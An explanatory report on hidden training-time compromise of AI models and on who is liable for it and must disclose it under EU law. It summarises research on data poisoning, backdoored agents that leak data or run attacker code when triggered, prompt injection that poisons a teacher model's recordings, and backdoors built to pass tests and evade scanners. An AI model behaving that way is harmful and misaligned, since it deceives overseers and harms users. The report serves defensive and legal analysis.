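# Hidden training-time compromise in AI models: who is liable and who must disclose it

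## What is a hidden training-time compromise, and who handles a model before it reaches a user?

A training-time compromise is the deliberate corruption of an artificial intelligence (AI) model through its training data, its training process or the pre-trained parts used to build it. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. A training program adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the examples in the training data. Anyone who can alter the examples, the program or the weights can therefore change what the finished model does. The compromise is hidden if the companies that sell and use the model don't know about it.

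Many companies build products around a model trained by another firm, which may have used data that a third party collected. A corrupted model can therefore pass through several companies before it harms anyone, even if all of them acted honestly. Legislators and courts still have to decide which of them should have guarded against the corruption, who must warn whom once someone discovers it, and who pays for the harm.

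Ordinary software raises the same questions, but experts can read it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) separates "symbolic" artefacts, such as scripts and configuration files, from "trained" ones, such as weights. A reviewer can work out what a script does by reading it, but cannot work out a model's behaviour by inspecting its weights, because that behaviour emerged from data and a partly random process. Checksums also help less than usual. A checksum is a short fingerprint of a file, and a match indicates that the file is the one its publisher fingerprinted. But developers cannot repeat a training run and get identical weights, so a buyer cannot use a match to verify that the weights came from the process the publisher describes.

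### The forms of compromise

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attributes the opportunity to the volume of data that training requires. It cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. To get that much, developers scrape text from all over the web. Some dataset publishers distribute only a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy one of the listed domains and put new content there. The attacker needs no access to the developer to do this. However, *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out that the attacker has little control, because the planted material may not survive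 the developer's filters or may not have the intended effect.

A backdoor is a result rather than a method. It is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write this as a rule with two branches. Let *o* be what the model observes, *t* the trigger, and π the model's way of choosing an action:

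- π(*o*) = π†(*o*), the attacker's behaviour, if *o* contains *t*
- π(*o*) = π\*(*o*), the normal behaviour, otherwise

The attacker needs the first branch to fire reliably and the second to work well enough that the model passes its tests and sells. The trigger must also be rare in normal use, or users would stumble on it. If the model only writes text, the backdoor can only make that text bad. It can do more in *agents*, which are models that act through software tools. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, lists planning, tool calls, command execution and data theft among the things a backdoor can affect.

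Poisoning does not always produce a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne use "sabotage" for attacks that make a model worse and "subversion" for attacks that make it serve the attacker. Subversion includes giving every answer a political slant, which testers can find fairly easily because it appears without a trigger.

Model poisoning means tampering with a pre-trained model or its weights before someone else builds on it. An attacker might publish a doctored model for others to download, or replace genuine stored weights with doctored ones. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a narrower purpose, does not reliably remove the tampering. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors persisted through a downstream user's fine-tuning, and other work in which they persisted through additional safety training.

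Definitions of model poisoning differ on borderline cases, which could matter in a dispute. NIST's definition, from Vassilev and colleagues, includes any poisoning that works through control of the model's parameters. The EU's AI Act uses the term more narrowly, for attempts to manipulate "pre-trained components used in training", according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. If an attacker swaps the finished weights on a company's server and nobody trains them further, the attack fits NIST's definition. It does not obviously fit the Act's phrase, although a broader sentence in the same paragraph, on unauthorised third parties who alter a system's outputs, probably covers it. The provision concerns only high-risk systems and applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page.

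An attacker can also plant the compromise during fine-tuning. In one set-up that Boisvert and colleagues tested, the attacker poses as a data vendor and supplies recordings of an agent at work, a few of which pair a trigger with a malicious action. Those few were enough to make the trained agent leak confidential user information with a success rate above 80%. The experiments used small open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, so the rate may not carry over to the largest current systems. But models of about that size could plausibly run on a device in someone's home.

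The last route is through an insider. Data for the later stages of training is mostly private, Banerjee and Aarne note, so poisoning it usually takes inside access, and an insider can study the company's filters and write material that gets past them. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) cite press accounts of a ByteDance intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code. They concede that information on the incident is limited. An insider may do nothing technically that an outsider could not do after a break-in, but an insider attack raises the extra legal question of whether the employer is liable for what the employee did.

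Some writers use these terms more broadly. Penningtons Law's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, for instance, counts accidental corruption of training data as poisoning. Such accidents can cause harm, but they involve no attacker, and much of the legal difficulty here arises because a third party committed the wrong, rather than the companies between the attacker and the user.

### Malicious files and prompt injection

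Two other attacks are easy to confuse with a training-time compromise. One is malicious code in a model file. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that loading a model can run an attacker's program. Some file formats, notably Python's "pickle", can execute code when opened. Some models also come with extra program files, which run with the user's privileges if the user switches on a setting that trusts remote code. The attacker can then steal passwords or take control of the machine, even though the model itself may behave normally.

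This is conventional malware stored in a model file, and conventional tools work against some of it. The SafeTensors file format blocks the first of the two routes but, as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes, does nothing about malicious behaviour in the weights. A company that scans a model file for malware therefore learns very little about whether the model has a backdoor.

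The other is prompt injection, which attacks a model in use. Applications combine their own trusted instructions with text from elsewhere, such as an email or a web page, and an attacker hides instructions in that text. This does not change the model's weights, so the attack ends when the text is removed, whereas a backdoor remains in every copy of the model.

Prompt injection against one model can, however, lead to a training-time compromise of another, even if the attacker never touches the dataset. Developers increasingly train agents on recordings of a stronger "teacher" model as it browses websites and uses tools. Boisvert and colleagues planted hidden instructions in the pages and tools that the teacher visited. The teacher followed them, its recordings went into the training set, and the new agent learned to repeat the malicious action whenever the trigger appeared. In their retail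 test, 200 of about 4,000 recordings were poisoned; in a web-browsing test, 1,242 of about 54,000 were.

### From data supplier to affected person

Between the raw data and the person who may suffer harm there are typically five kinds of organisation.

| Role | What it receives | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Web pages, user content, labels from contractors | What enters the dataset, and the record of where it came from |
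| Developer: trains a model and releases it or sells access | Datasets, sometimes another firm's model | Filtering, training, testing, release, documentation |
| Hosting platform | Model files and descriptions from whoever uploads them | Upload rules, scans, warnings, removal |
| Integrator: builds another party's model into its own product | Weights, or remote access to a model; whatever documentation exists | Fine-tuning, what the model can operate, product tests, updates |
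| Deployer: uses the finished system in its own activities | A product or service with instructions | Where the system runs, its permissions, human supervision |
| Affected person | The consequences | Usually very little |

A single firm can have several of these roles. A large technology company may gather the data, train the model, host it and sell the product. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own records is an integrator, deployer and data supplier. Public bodies that buy AI systems are deployers with unusual bargaining power.

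Legal texts and standards sometimes define these roles differently. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, uses "developer" for anyone who creates or adapts a model, including an integrator that fine-tunes one. Its "system operators" include both businesses that deploy a system themselves and contractors that do it for them. It does not list platforms that only host models as a separate stakeholder. Yet Hugging Face, the best-known platform, held around 2.1 million models in January 2026 and gains thousands more a day, a volume that makes manual review impractical, according to Siddiq and colleagues. They describe how users treat a platform's reputation and a model's download count as signs of safety, while the platform relies on contributors to publish responsibly and contributors rely on the platform to check models.

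Parties further along the chain usually know less about how a model was trained. The developer has, or once had, the training data. An integrator that downloads a model gets the weights but often not the data, and one that pays for remote access gets neither. Reese and colleagues built their research programme around finding backdoors in finished models because many organisations can see little or nothing of the original training. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) note in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that firms now train models on other models' outputs, which carry no mark of the model that produced them.

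The integrator often has more control over the consequences than the developer. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know that somebody will connect it to a door. The integrator makes that decision, and can also require a second check before the model opens the door. So the party best able to see the cause is often not the one best able to limit the damage. Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a paper from an industry group, acknowledges that having so many contributors makes it increasingly difficult to determine who was responsible for a failure.

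### Duties to prevent, to disclose and to compensate

These organisations can have three kinds of legal duty. A duty to prevent applies before anything has gone wrong, and a regulator can often enforce it even if nobody has been harmed. A duty to disclose typically begins when a company learns of a compromise or an attack, which it must then report to a regulator, a customer or the public. A duty to compensate begins once harm has occurred.

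A company can meet one of these duties and still breach another. A developer with excellent security may owe compensation under a rule that applies however careful it was. A careless developer may be fined even if nobody ever triggers the backdoor and there are no victims to compensate. People also need more than compensation after a failure. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish compensation ("reparation") from stopping the harm ("recourse") and correcting it ("repair"). Penningtons Law observes that repairing a poisoned model often means retraining it rather than applying a quick patch. Nobody downstream can ask for that repair until they learn of the problem.

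Claims for compensation rest mainly on three legal grounds. One is *negligence*, where the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused the damage. In a case about a hidden backdoor, the argument will centre on what a reasonable company would have checked and whether the check would have found the backdoor.

*Strict liability* is a duty to compensate for harm caused by a defective product, without proof that the maker was careless. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Some systems of strict liability allow a development-risk defence, under which the maker is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Whether the defect was discoverable can therefore still matter, but the test is the general state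 of knowledge, not the efforts of one firm.

A *contract warranty* is a promise about the thing sold. If a data supplier warrants that its dataset is free of malicious material and that proves false, the buyer can usually claim without proving the supplier was careless. Penningtons Law advises businesses to ask AI vendors for warranties of data integrity, audit rights, deadlines for reporting incidents and an explicit allocation of liability. These terms generally do little for anyone outside the contract, and suppliers often cap their liability. Free downloads commonly come with a licence that disclaims every warranty.

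### An invented case: the home-security assistant

In this hypothetical case, an attacker adds doctored examples to a public dataset of household voice commands. In each one, an odd phrase leads the assistant to unlock a door and erase its stored files. A developer trains a model on the dataset, along with much other material, and releases the weights through a hosting platform. An integrator downloads them, fine-tunes the model on its own clean data, and sells a home-security assistant that runs on a hub in the customer's house. The hub controls the front-door lock and stores the family's files. The backdoor survives the fine-tuning, and the data supplier, developer, platform and integrator are all unaware of it.

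One evening an intruder says the phrase at the door. The lock opens, and the resident is injured in a struggle. The assistant also wipes the hub, which held the only copies of the family's photographs. The resident's home business closes for several weeks and loses income. The police do not find the attacker or the intruder.

The household bought the product for private use, so the case has no deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system in its own activities. A landlord who installed and ran the same assistant for tenants would be a deployer. If the attacker had instead poisoned the integrator's fine-tuning data or swapped the weights on the hosting platform, the original developer would have released a sound model.

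The integrator has sold the same hub, with the same backdoor, to other households where nobody has spoken the phrase. In those homes the compromise is dormant, meaning that it is present in a deployed model but, as far as anyone knows, has not been used.

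## Has it happened, and could anyone have noticed?

A negligence claim by the injured resident would depend on whether the integrator should have foreseen a poisoned model and could have found this backdoor. Researchers have published warnings for years, so ignorance of the general danger is now hard to excuse. But finding a particular backdoor before anyone uses it is much harder, and the best tools need access to a model's weights, which many companies in the chain do not have.

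### The public record

The best-documented attacks involve malicious code in shared model files, which is not a training-time compromise. The security firm HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release. The repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a program that fetched data-stealing malware onto Windows machines. It reached Hugging Face's top trending list and had more than 200,000 downloads before the platform removed it in May 2026. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, by the pseudonymous researcher halaali198 (2026), reports a smaller case from March. The file posed as a known language model but contained no weights, only code that gave an attacker remote control of the computer. Users had downloaded it 108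 times in three days, and every scanner on the platform had either passed it or not yet checked it. The security firm ReversingLabs found similar files, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*.

This evidence is strong, because the investigators had the files and could show what the code did. The download counts are weaker evidence of the number of victims, since a user also had to run the program.

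Hugging Face has also had a break-in. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the entire intrusion, and that the company has seen no evidence that the attacker tampered with public models or datasets. That is the company's own account, but a platform can check for such tampering fairly well if it has kept the old checksums of its files.

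The evidence on the seeding of training data consists mainly of feasibility studies. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines public discussion interfaces, the parts of websites where outsiders can post. Earlier research had concentrated on established sources such as Wikipedia and ignored the filtering that developers apply to scraped text. Graf and colleagues built a method to estimate how much planted text gets through both the web crawl and the filters, and concluded that attacks by this route are feasible. They did not identify any such attack on a commercial developer.

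Neither these incidents nor the alleged sabotage at ByteDance is a confirmed backdoor in a deployed commercial model. But the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety. Banerjee points out that victims of sabotage are reluctant to publicise it and attackers have no reason to, so the most successful operations may be the ones nobody hears about. The victim of a backdoor may not even know it is there. A defendant would therefore be unwise to argue that the danger is imaginary, but a claimant will struggle to cite earlier victims whose experience the defendant ignored.

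### How much poison it takes

The figure business readers are most likely to see is 250 documents. It comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make very large models impractical to poison.

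To test this, the researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to plant a simple backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The larger models received far more clean text, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a much smaller share. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. A rise of 50 marked visibly degraded text. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work.

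The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the attacker's share of the training text was

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%.

A data supplier could therefore truthfully certify a dataset as 99.999% clean and still deliver enough poisoned data for this attack. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion weights, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

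However, the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which is a nuisance but would not help an attacker steal anything. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both points. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which they had poisoned 0.1%. They then gave each model three further stages of clean training, which turned it into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored agent tried to download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

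The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if it misbehaved at least once. That is a generous measure for the attacker, but a reasonable one for a product that many people use many times. The results depended heavily on the size of the model and the kind of trigger:

| Model size (weights) | Trigger made of ordinary text, already in the user's request | Trigger made of an odd string that the attacker must insert |
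|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% of prompts | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A user can trigger the ordinary-text version without any attacker present. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, because attack success rose with model size throughout their range. They have not tested the largest models, which are orders of magnitude bigger.

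The 0.1% dose was also roughly half a million documents, far more than 250. When the researchers cut it to 2,500 documents, the agent misbehaved on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single run that used the weaker trigger. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, correctly tells businesses that 250 documents can create a backdoor, but nobody has shown that so few can create one that reliably takes over a machine. A determined attacker may still be able to poison half a million documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that manipulating Wikipedia alone could poison about 0.27% of a widely used training dataset.

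### What ordinary testing missed

A company that buys or builds a model normally tests how well it does its job. Hu and colleagues ran such tests on models they had poisoned, and even a careful tester would have approved the models based on the results. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after the initial training, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. The finished agents never issued the malicious command in response to ordinary command-line requests without the trigger.

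Boisvert and colleagues also found that their poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data. They then tested several precautions a careful integrator might take.

After further training on thousands of clean examples, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time in the tool-use test and every time in the web-browsing test. Reinforcement learning raised the share of tasks completed from 35% to 45% but left the attack's success rate above 99%. The reward depended only on finishing the task, which a backdoored agent can do while leaking the data. These results, at least those from training on clean data, may overstate how hard a typical backdoor is to remove, because the starting models had learned from data in which a quarter or a half of the examples were malicious.

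Boisvert and colleagues also tested screening the data, running four safety filters over the poisoned recordings. Where the attacker had supplied the recordings directly, the best filter caught under 8% of the malicious ones. In the tool-use test, that filter also flagged about half of the harmless recordings because they contained addresses and card numbers. When instructions hidden in a web page were visible in the poisoned recordings, one filter caught 69% of them with no false alarms. More than 370 poisoned recordings would still have passed, which, judging by the researchers' other results, is enough for the backdoor to work at least some of the time.

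They also tried a detector that compares a model's internal activity with a record of normal behaviour. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of the harmless tasks in one test and all of them in the other, because the record came from different kinds of task. With so many false alarms, an integrator would have had to ignore the detector.

The persistence of backdoors first drew wide attention with Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which they survived several kinds of safety training. The researchers put those backdoors in deliberately by fine-tuning, but Hu and colleagues have since shown that one can start in scraped web text and survive to the finished agent. Defences have also improved. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of such attacks, cites a method of further training that removed backdoors more effectively without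 knowledge of the trigger. It also cites simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, these ranked a triggered case above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. However, they need access to the running model's internals, and they detect the problem when the trigger arrives rather than before the product is sold.

Checking the training data won't reveal a backdoor that an attacker added without changing that data. In November 2026, TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reported that Microsoft researchers had backdoored an agent by editing a handful of its neurons, the small computing units that make up a model. Other attacks don't change the weights either. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, altered the prompt templates and settings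 files that accompany a model. In tests on fifteen models, the surrounding software changed the answers after the model had produced them.

Despite its name, conjunctive poisoning leaves the model itself uncorrupted, so it is not a training-time compromise. This could decide a lawsuit, because the fault lies with whoever packaged or republished the files, not the original developer. An expert who examined only the weights would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that nobody had tampered with the product.

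### What the undetectability theorem proves

A company that missed a backdoor might cite *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) as mathematical proof that backdoors are undetectable. The paper's example is a bank that hires a dishonest outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can turn a refusal into an approval by making a tiny change to the application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

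In their formal version, honest training produces a classifier *h*, which answers each input with +1 or −1. Dishonest training produces a different classifier *h̃* together with a key *k*. A procedure called Activate uses the key to turn any input *x* into a nearby input *x′* with the opposite answer:

*x′* = Activate(*x*; *k*), where *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*).

The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *h̃* from *h* appreciably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem, which excludes a search that would take longer than the age of the universe.

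Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two levels of access. In the first, the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, and the dishonest firm can hide a backdoor in any classifier. The construction uses digital signatures, which let a computer verify that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Finding even one application on which the two classifiers disagree would amount to forging a signature, which the proof assumes is infeasible.

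If the bank has the full weights and the training data, the result is more surprising but much narrower. The firm follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. The bank still cannot detect the tampering, provided that certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for models built on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, which are both much simpler than today's language models.

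The theorem also differs from the home-security case in its attacker, who is the developer and controls the training. Someone who plants text on the web controls much less, and Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that data poisoning could meet their standard, because existing statistical methods detect its traces. The theorem therefore does little to help an honest developer with full access argue, for example under the development-risk defence, that science could not have found the defect. It is more useful to a customer that could only query a dishonest supplier's model.

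Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has since proved a result that favours the investigator. Let *V* be the attacker's rule for which inputs are triggers, and *S* the set of labelled examples used to teach it. If training on *S* produces a model that follows the rule with an error rate of at most ε, then the function

*h*<sub>S</sub>(*x*) = "does the backdoor fire on *x* in the model trained on *S*?"

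predicts *V* with the same maximum error. In other words, the attacker's training procedure is itself a way of learning the rule. An investigator with as many labelled examples as the attacker had can repeat the procedure and recover it. Conversely, if a rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker cannot plant it by this kind of poisoning either.

The result covers backdoors that enter the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, and the investigator needs both the model's weights and examples that trigger the backdoor. Those examples usually come from an incident that has already happened. Kaneko states that the proof concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor. It would help experts after the burglary if a recording of the phrase survives, but the only recording may have been on the wiped hub. The integrator had no such examples when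 it decided whether to sell the product.

### What the new scanners can find

Several research groups have built tools for that earlier stage. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) describes a scanner for models whose weights are available. It relies on three patterns in backdoored models. They tend to have memorised their poisoning examples and will output fragments of them when prompted in a certain way. They process the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt. An approximate version of the trigger also often works, so the scanner does not have to guess it exactly. The scanner extracts memorised text, searches it for suspicious phrases and ranks the candidate triggers. The user does not need to know the trigger or what the backdoor does in advance.

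*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoor always produced the same response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, a response that varies from case to case. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

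Finding 88% of the poisoned models is a good result, but the clean sample is too small to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass thirteen clean models in a row about 5% of the time. On a platform with 2.1 million models, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 21,000 mistaken warnings. That rate is much less of a problem for an integrator that scans one model before building a product on it, because it can investigate a single warning by hand.

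Other researchers have found cases that defeat this approach. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) took a publicly released scanner that reconstructs triggers and tested it on 18 models that had been poisoned to give biased answers on a particular task, without any trigger. The scanner flagged none of them, though the text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the biased content, which might have made a human reader suspicious. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined the assumption that backdoored models reveal their poisoning data. It sampled 512 outputs from a model with a known backdoor, and only one was related to the backdoor. Microsoft itself recommends its scanner as one defence among several.

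*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a newer method that searches a model's weights for traces of the trigger, without running the model. It recovered part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, across two types of small model with a few hundred million weights each. When the attacker trained the model specifically to evade the method, traces remained in places, but the overall ranking no longer put the trigger first. Khilar reports this weakness but does not fix it. Any published scanner may have the same problem, since an attacker can test a model against it before release.

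Independent auditors often have a model's weights but not its training data. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides a collection of poisoned models for comparing detection methods that work without that data. Some of these models do unusually badly on tests of truthfulness, and poisoning makes them easier to prompt into breaking their safety rules. This does not contradict the clean results of Hu and colleagues and of Boisvert and colleagues, who measured general ability and task completion. Together, the findings suggest that an auditor should test more than whether the product works. But an unusually low truthfulness score is only a reason to investigate further, because many faults unrelated to poisoning could cause it.

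A customer that reaches a model only over the internet has far fewer options. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's outputs, but it looks only for models that have learned to write insecure code. The customer can still limit what the model is able to do, which doesn't require finding the backdoor. Hu and colleagues consider this the more practical defence in general, since nobody can guarantee clean data. They recommend running agents with minimal permissions in an isolated environment and asking a person to confirm dangerous actions.

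### What each party could have discovered

By December 2026, a company selling AI products would find it hard to claim that it had never heard of the danger. Microsoft had described model backdoors on its public security blog in February. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft published on 12 November, explained how poisoned datasets and models can make coding agents run malicious programs. The trade press had picked up the warning by 4 December, in an article by Anand. A product that went on sale in 2023, before these warnings, would have to be judged differently.

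Whether the integrator of the home-security assistant could have found the backdoor depends on when it looked and how the assistant processes speech. The integrator had the weights, and the model was probably small enough to fall within the range that Microsoft tested. The backdoor responds to an odd phrase with the same actions each time, and Microsoft's scanner is best at finding backdoors of that kind. If the assistant first converts speech into text, a scan in the autumn of 2026 would have had a fair chance of success. If the model processes sound directly, no published result shows how well the scanner would work, because Microsoft tested only text models. Before February 2026, the integrator could not have used this scanner.

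The table sets out what an honest party could realistically find with methods public in December 2026, before anyone has used the trigger.

| Party | Access | Could realistically discover | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Its own data, but no model | Crude or repetitive planted text; later changes to its own files | Poison that reads like ordinary text; any effect on a model |
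| Developer | Data, training process, weights and outputs | Some suspicious data; altered training code; many backdoors with a fixed response | Small amounts of well-disguised poison; backdoors whose response varies |
| Hosting platform | Model files, rarely the training data | Much malicious code; replaced files; some simple backdoors, if it can afford to scan weights | Most backdoors, given the number of uploads and the cost of false alarms |
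| Integrator that downloads the model | Weights, outputs and its own fine-tuning data | Many backdoors with a fixed response; poison in its own data, in part | Backdoors built to evade known scanners; the original source of the corruption |
| Integrator that pays for remote access | Outputs only | A constant slant or frequent errors; attempts at forbidden actions in its own product | Almost any backdoor with a rare trigger |
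| Deployer, including a public buyer | The product, its outputs and sometimes its logs | Faults that appear in normal use | A dormant compromise |
| Affected person | The product's behaviour at home or at work | Visible faults | A dormant compromise, and usually the cause of any later harm |

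## What must companies do to keep compromised models out of their products?

As of December 2026, hardly any company has a specific legal duty to check a model for backdoors before selling it. Two European Union laws will come close to creating one. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software products, and the AI Act sets rules for AI systems according to their use. Most of their preventive rules start in December 2027 or later.

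| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act: duties of developers of general-purpose models (Article 53) |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: duties to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: security duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: duties on design, third-party components and vulnerability handling |
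| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: the same security duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The high-risk duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) attributes the delay to the Digital Omnibus, an amendment EU legislators adopted in June 2026.

The hub in the home-security case must already meet some older rules. EU radio equipment law requires certain wireless devices to protect networks and personal data. General product safety law covers consumer dangers that no specialised law addresses, but neither law mentions poisoned training data.

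The Cyber Resilience Act applies to each individual unit, so a hub that first goes on sale in January 2028 must meet the 2027 rules even if the integrator designed it in 2026. For downloads, however, a manufacturer places each version of a program on the market only once, when it first supplies that version, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of official guidance. A model first sold as a download in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the new design rules, unless someone substantially modifies it.

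### Which models the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The Act covers any "product with digital elements". The term means software or hardware, including components sold separately, whose expected use involves a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. It also includes any "remote data processing" that the product needs in order to work.

The European Commission published guidance on these terms on 27 July 2026. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, but regulators use the guidance to interpret it consistently, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*. For software, the main test is where it runs. A program that customers obtain and run on their own equipment is a product. If a program runs on someone else's computers and customers only connect to it, that alone does not make it a product, according to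 the law firm Lewis Silkin's account of the guidance. An app installed on a phone is therefore covered, but one used only through a web browser generally is not, according to another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard.

Remote software is still covered if it processes data at a distance, the product cannot perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer designed it or took responsibility for its design. These three conditions apply to AI models roughly as follows.

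| How the customer gets the model | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Paid download | Probably, because the customer runs it |
| Free download under an open-source licence, with no monetisation | No, as far as the developer is concerned |
| Inside a home hub | Yes, as part of the hub |
| On the integrator's own server, which the hub needs | Yes, as remote data processing |
| On another company's server, which the hub contacts | The hub is covered; the other company's service generally is not |
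| Only through a website | Generally not |

The first row includes "probably" because the Act defines software as the part of a system that consists of "computer code". According to cyberresilienceact.eu, this includes machine code and source code. A file of weights is neither in the ordinary sense, since it contains numbers that a separate program uses. A regulator is unlikely to exempt a company that sells models for this reason, because the numbers determine what the program does and most models come with code to run them. CMS, a law firm, assumes that the Act applies to AI models. Whether weights count as software hardly matters for a model inside a device, because the manufacturer must secure the whole device, including its files.

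The fifth row leaves a gap, because the Act does not generally regulate an online model that another company runs. NIS2, a separate EU directive on network security, covers cloud providers of medium size and above, but it concerns the security of their networks and services, not of the hub. The integrator must still make the hub secure. The choice between a commercial online model and a downloaded one greatly affects what the integrator can check, but CMS concludes that it makes little difference to the integrator's legal position.

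### What the manufacturer must check

The Act places most duties on the "manufacturer", the company that markets a product under its own name. In the home-security case, this is the integrator. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a company that assembles components into a new product is the manufacturer of the whole product, even if it bought or adapted the components.

The manufacturer must assess the product's security risks and design it to have an appropriate level of security. It must also not sell a product with "known exploitable vulnerabilities". A backdoor is a vulnerability under the Act, which defines the term as a flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. But an integrator that does not know about the backdoor would not breach this rule by selling the hub. A regulator would have to argue that the integrator's design or checks were inadequate.

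Article 13(5) comes closest to a duty to look for a compromised model. It requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they integrate components from third parties, so that the components do not compromise the product's security. This includes free open-source components that nobody has supplied commercially. The European Union's legislators listed four possible checks in the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, and a manufacturer should consider one or more of them:

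- whether the component's maker has shown that it complies with the Act, for instance through the CE marking
- whether the component receives regular security updates
- whether public databases list any vulnerabilities in it
- whether additional security tests find a problem

These checks suit ordinary software libraries better than models. A free model that falls outside the Act will not have a CE marking under it. A developer can update a model regularly without knowing about its backdoor, and no database can list a backdoor that nobody has discovered. Only the additional tests, such as scanning the weights with a method like Microsoft's, have a reasonable chance of finding a backdoor.

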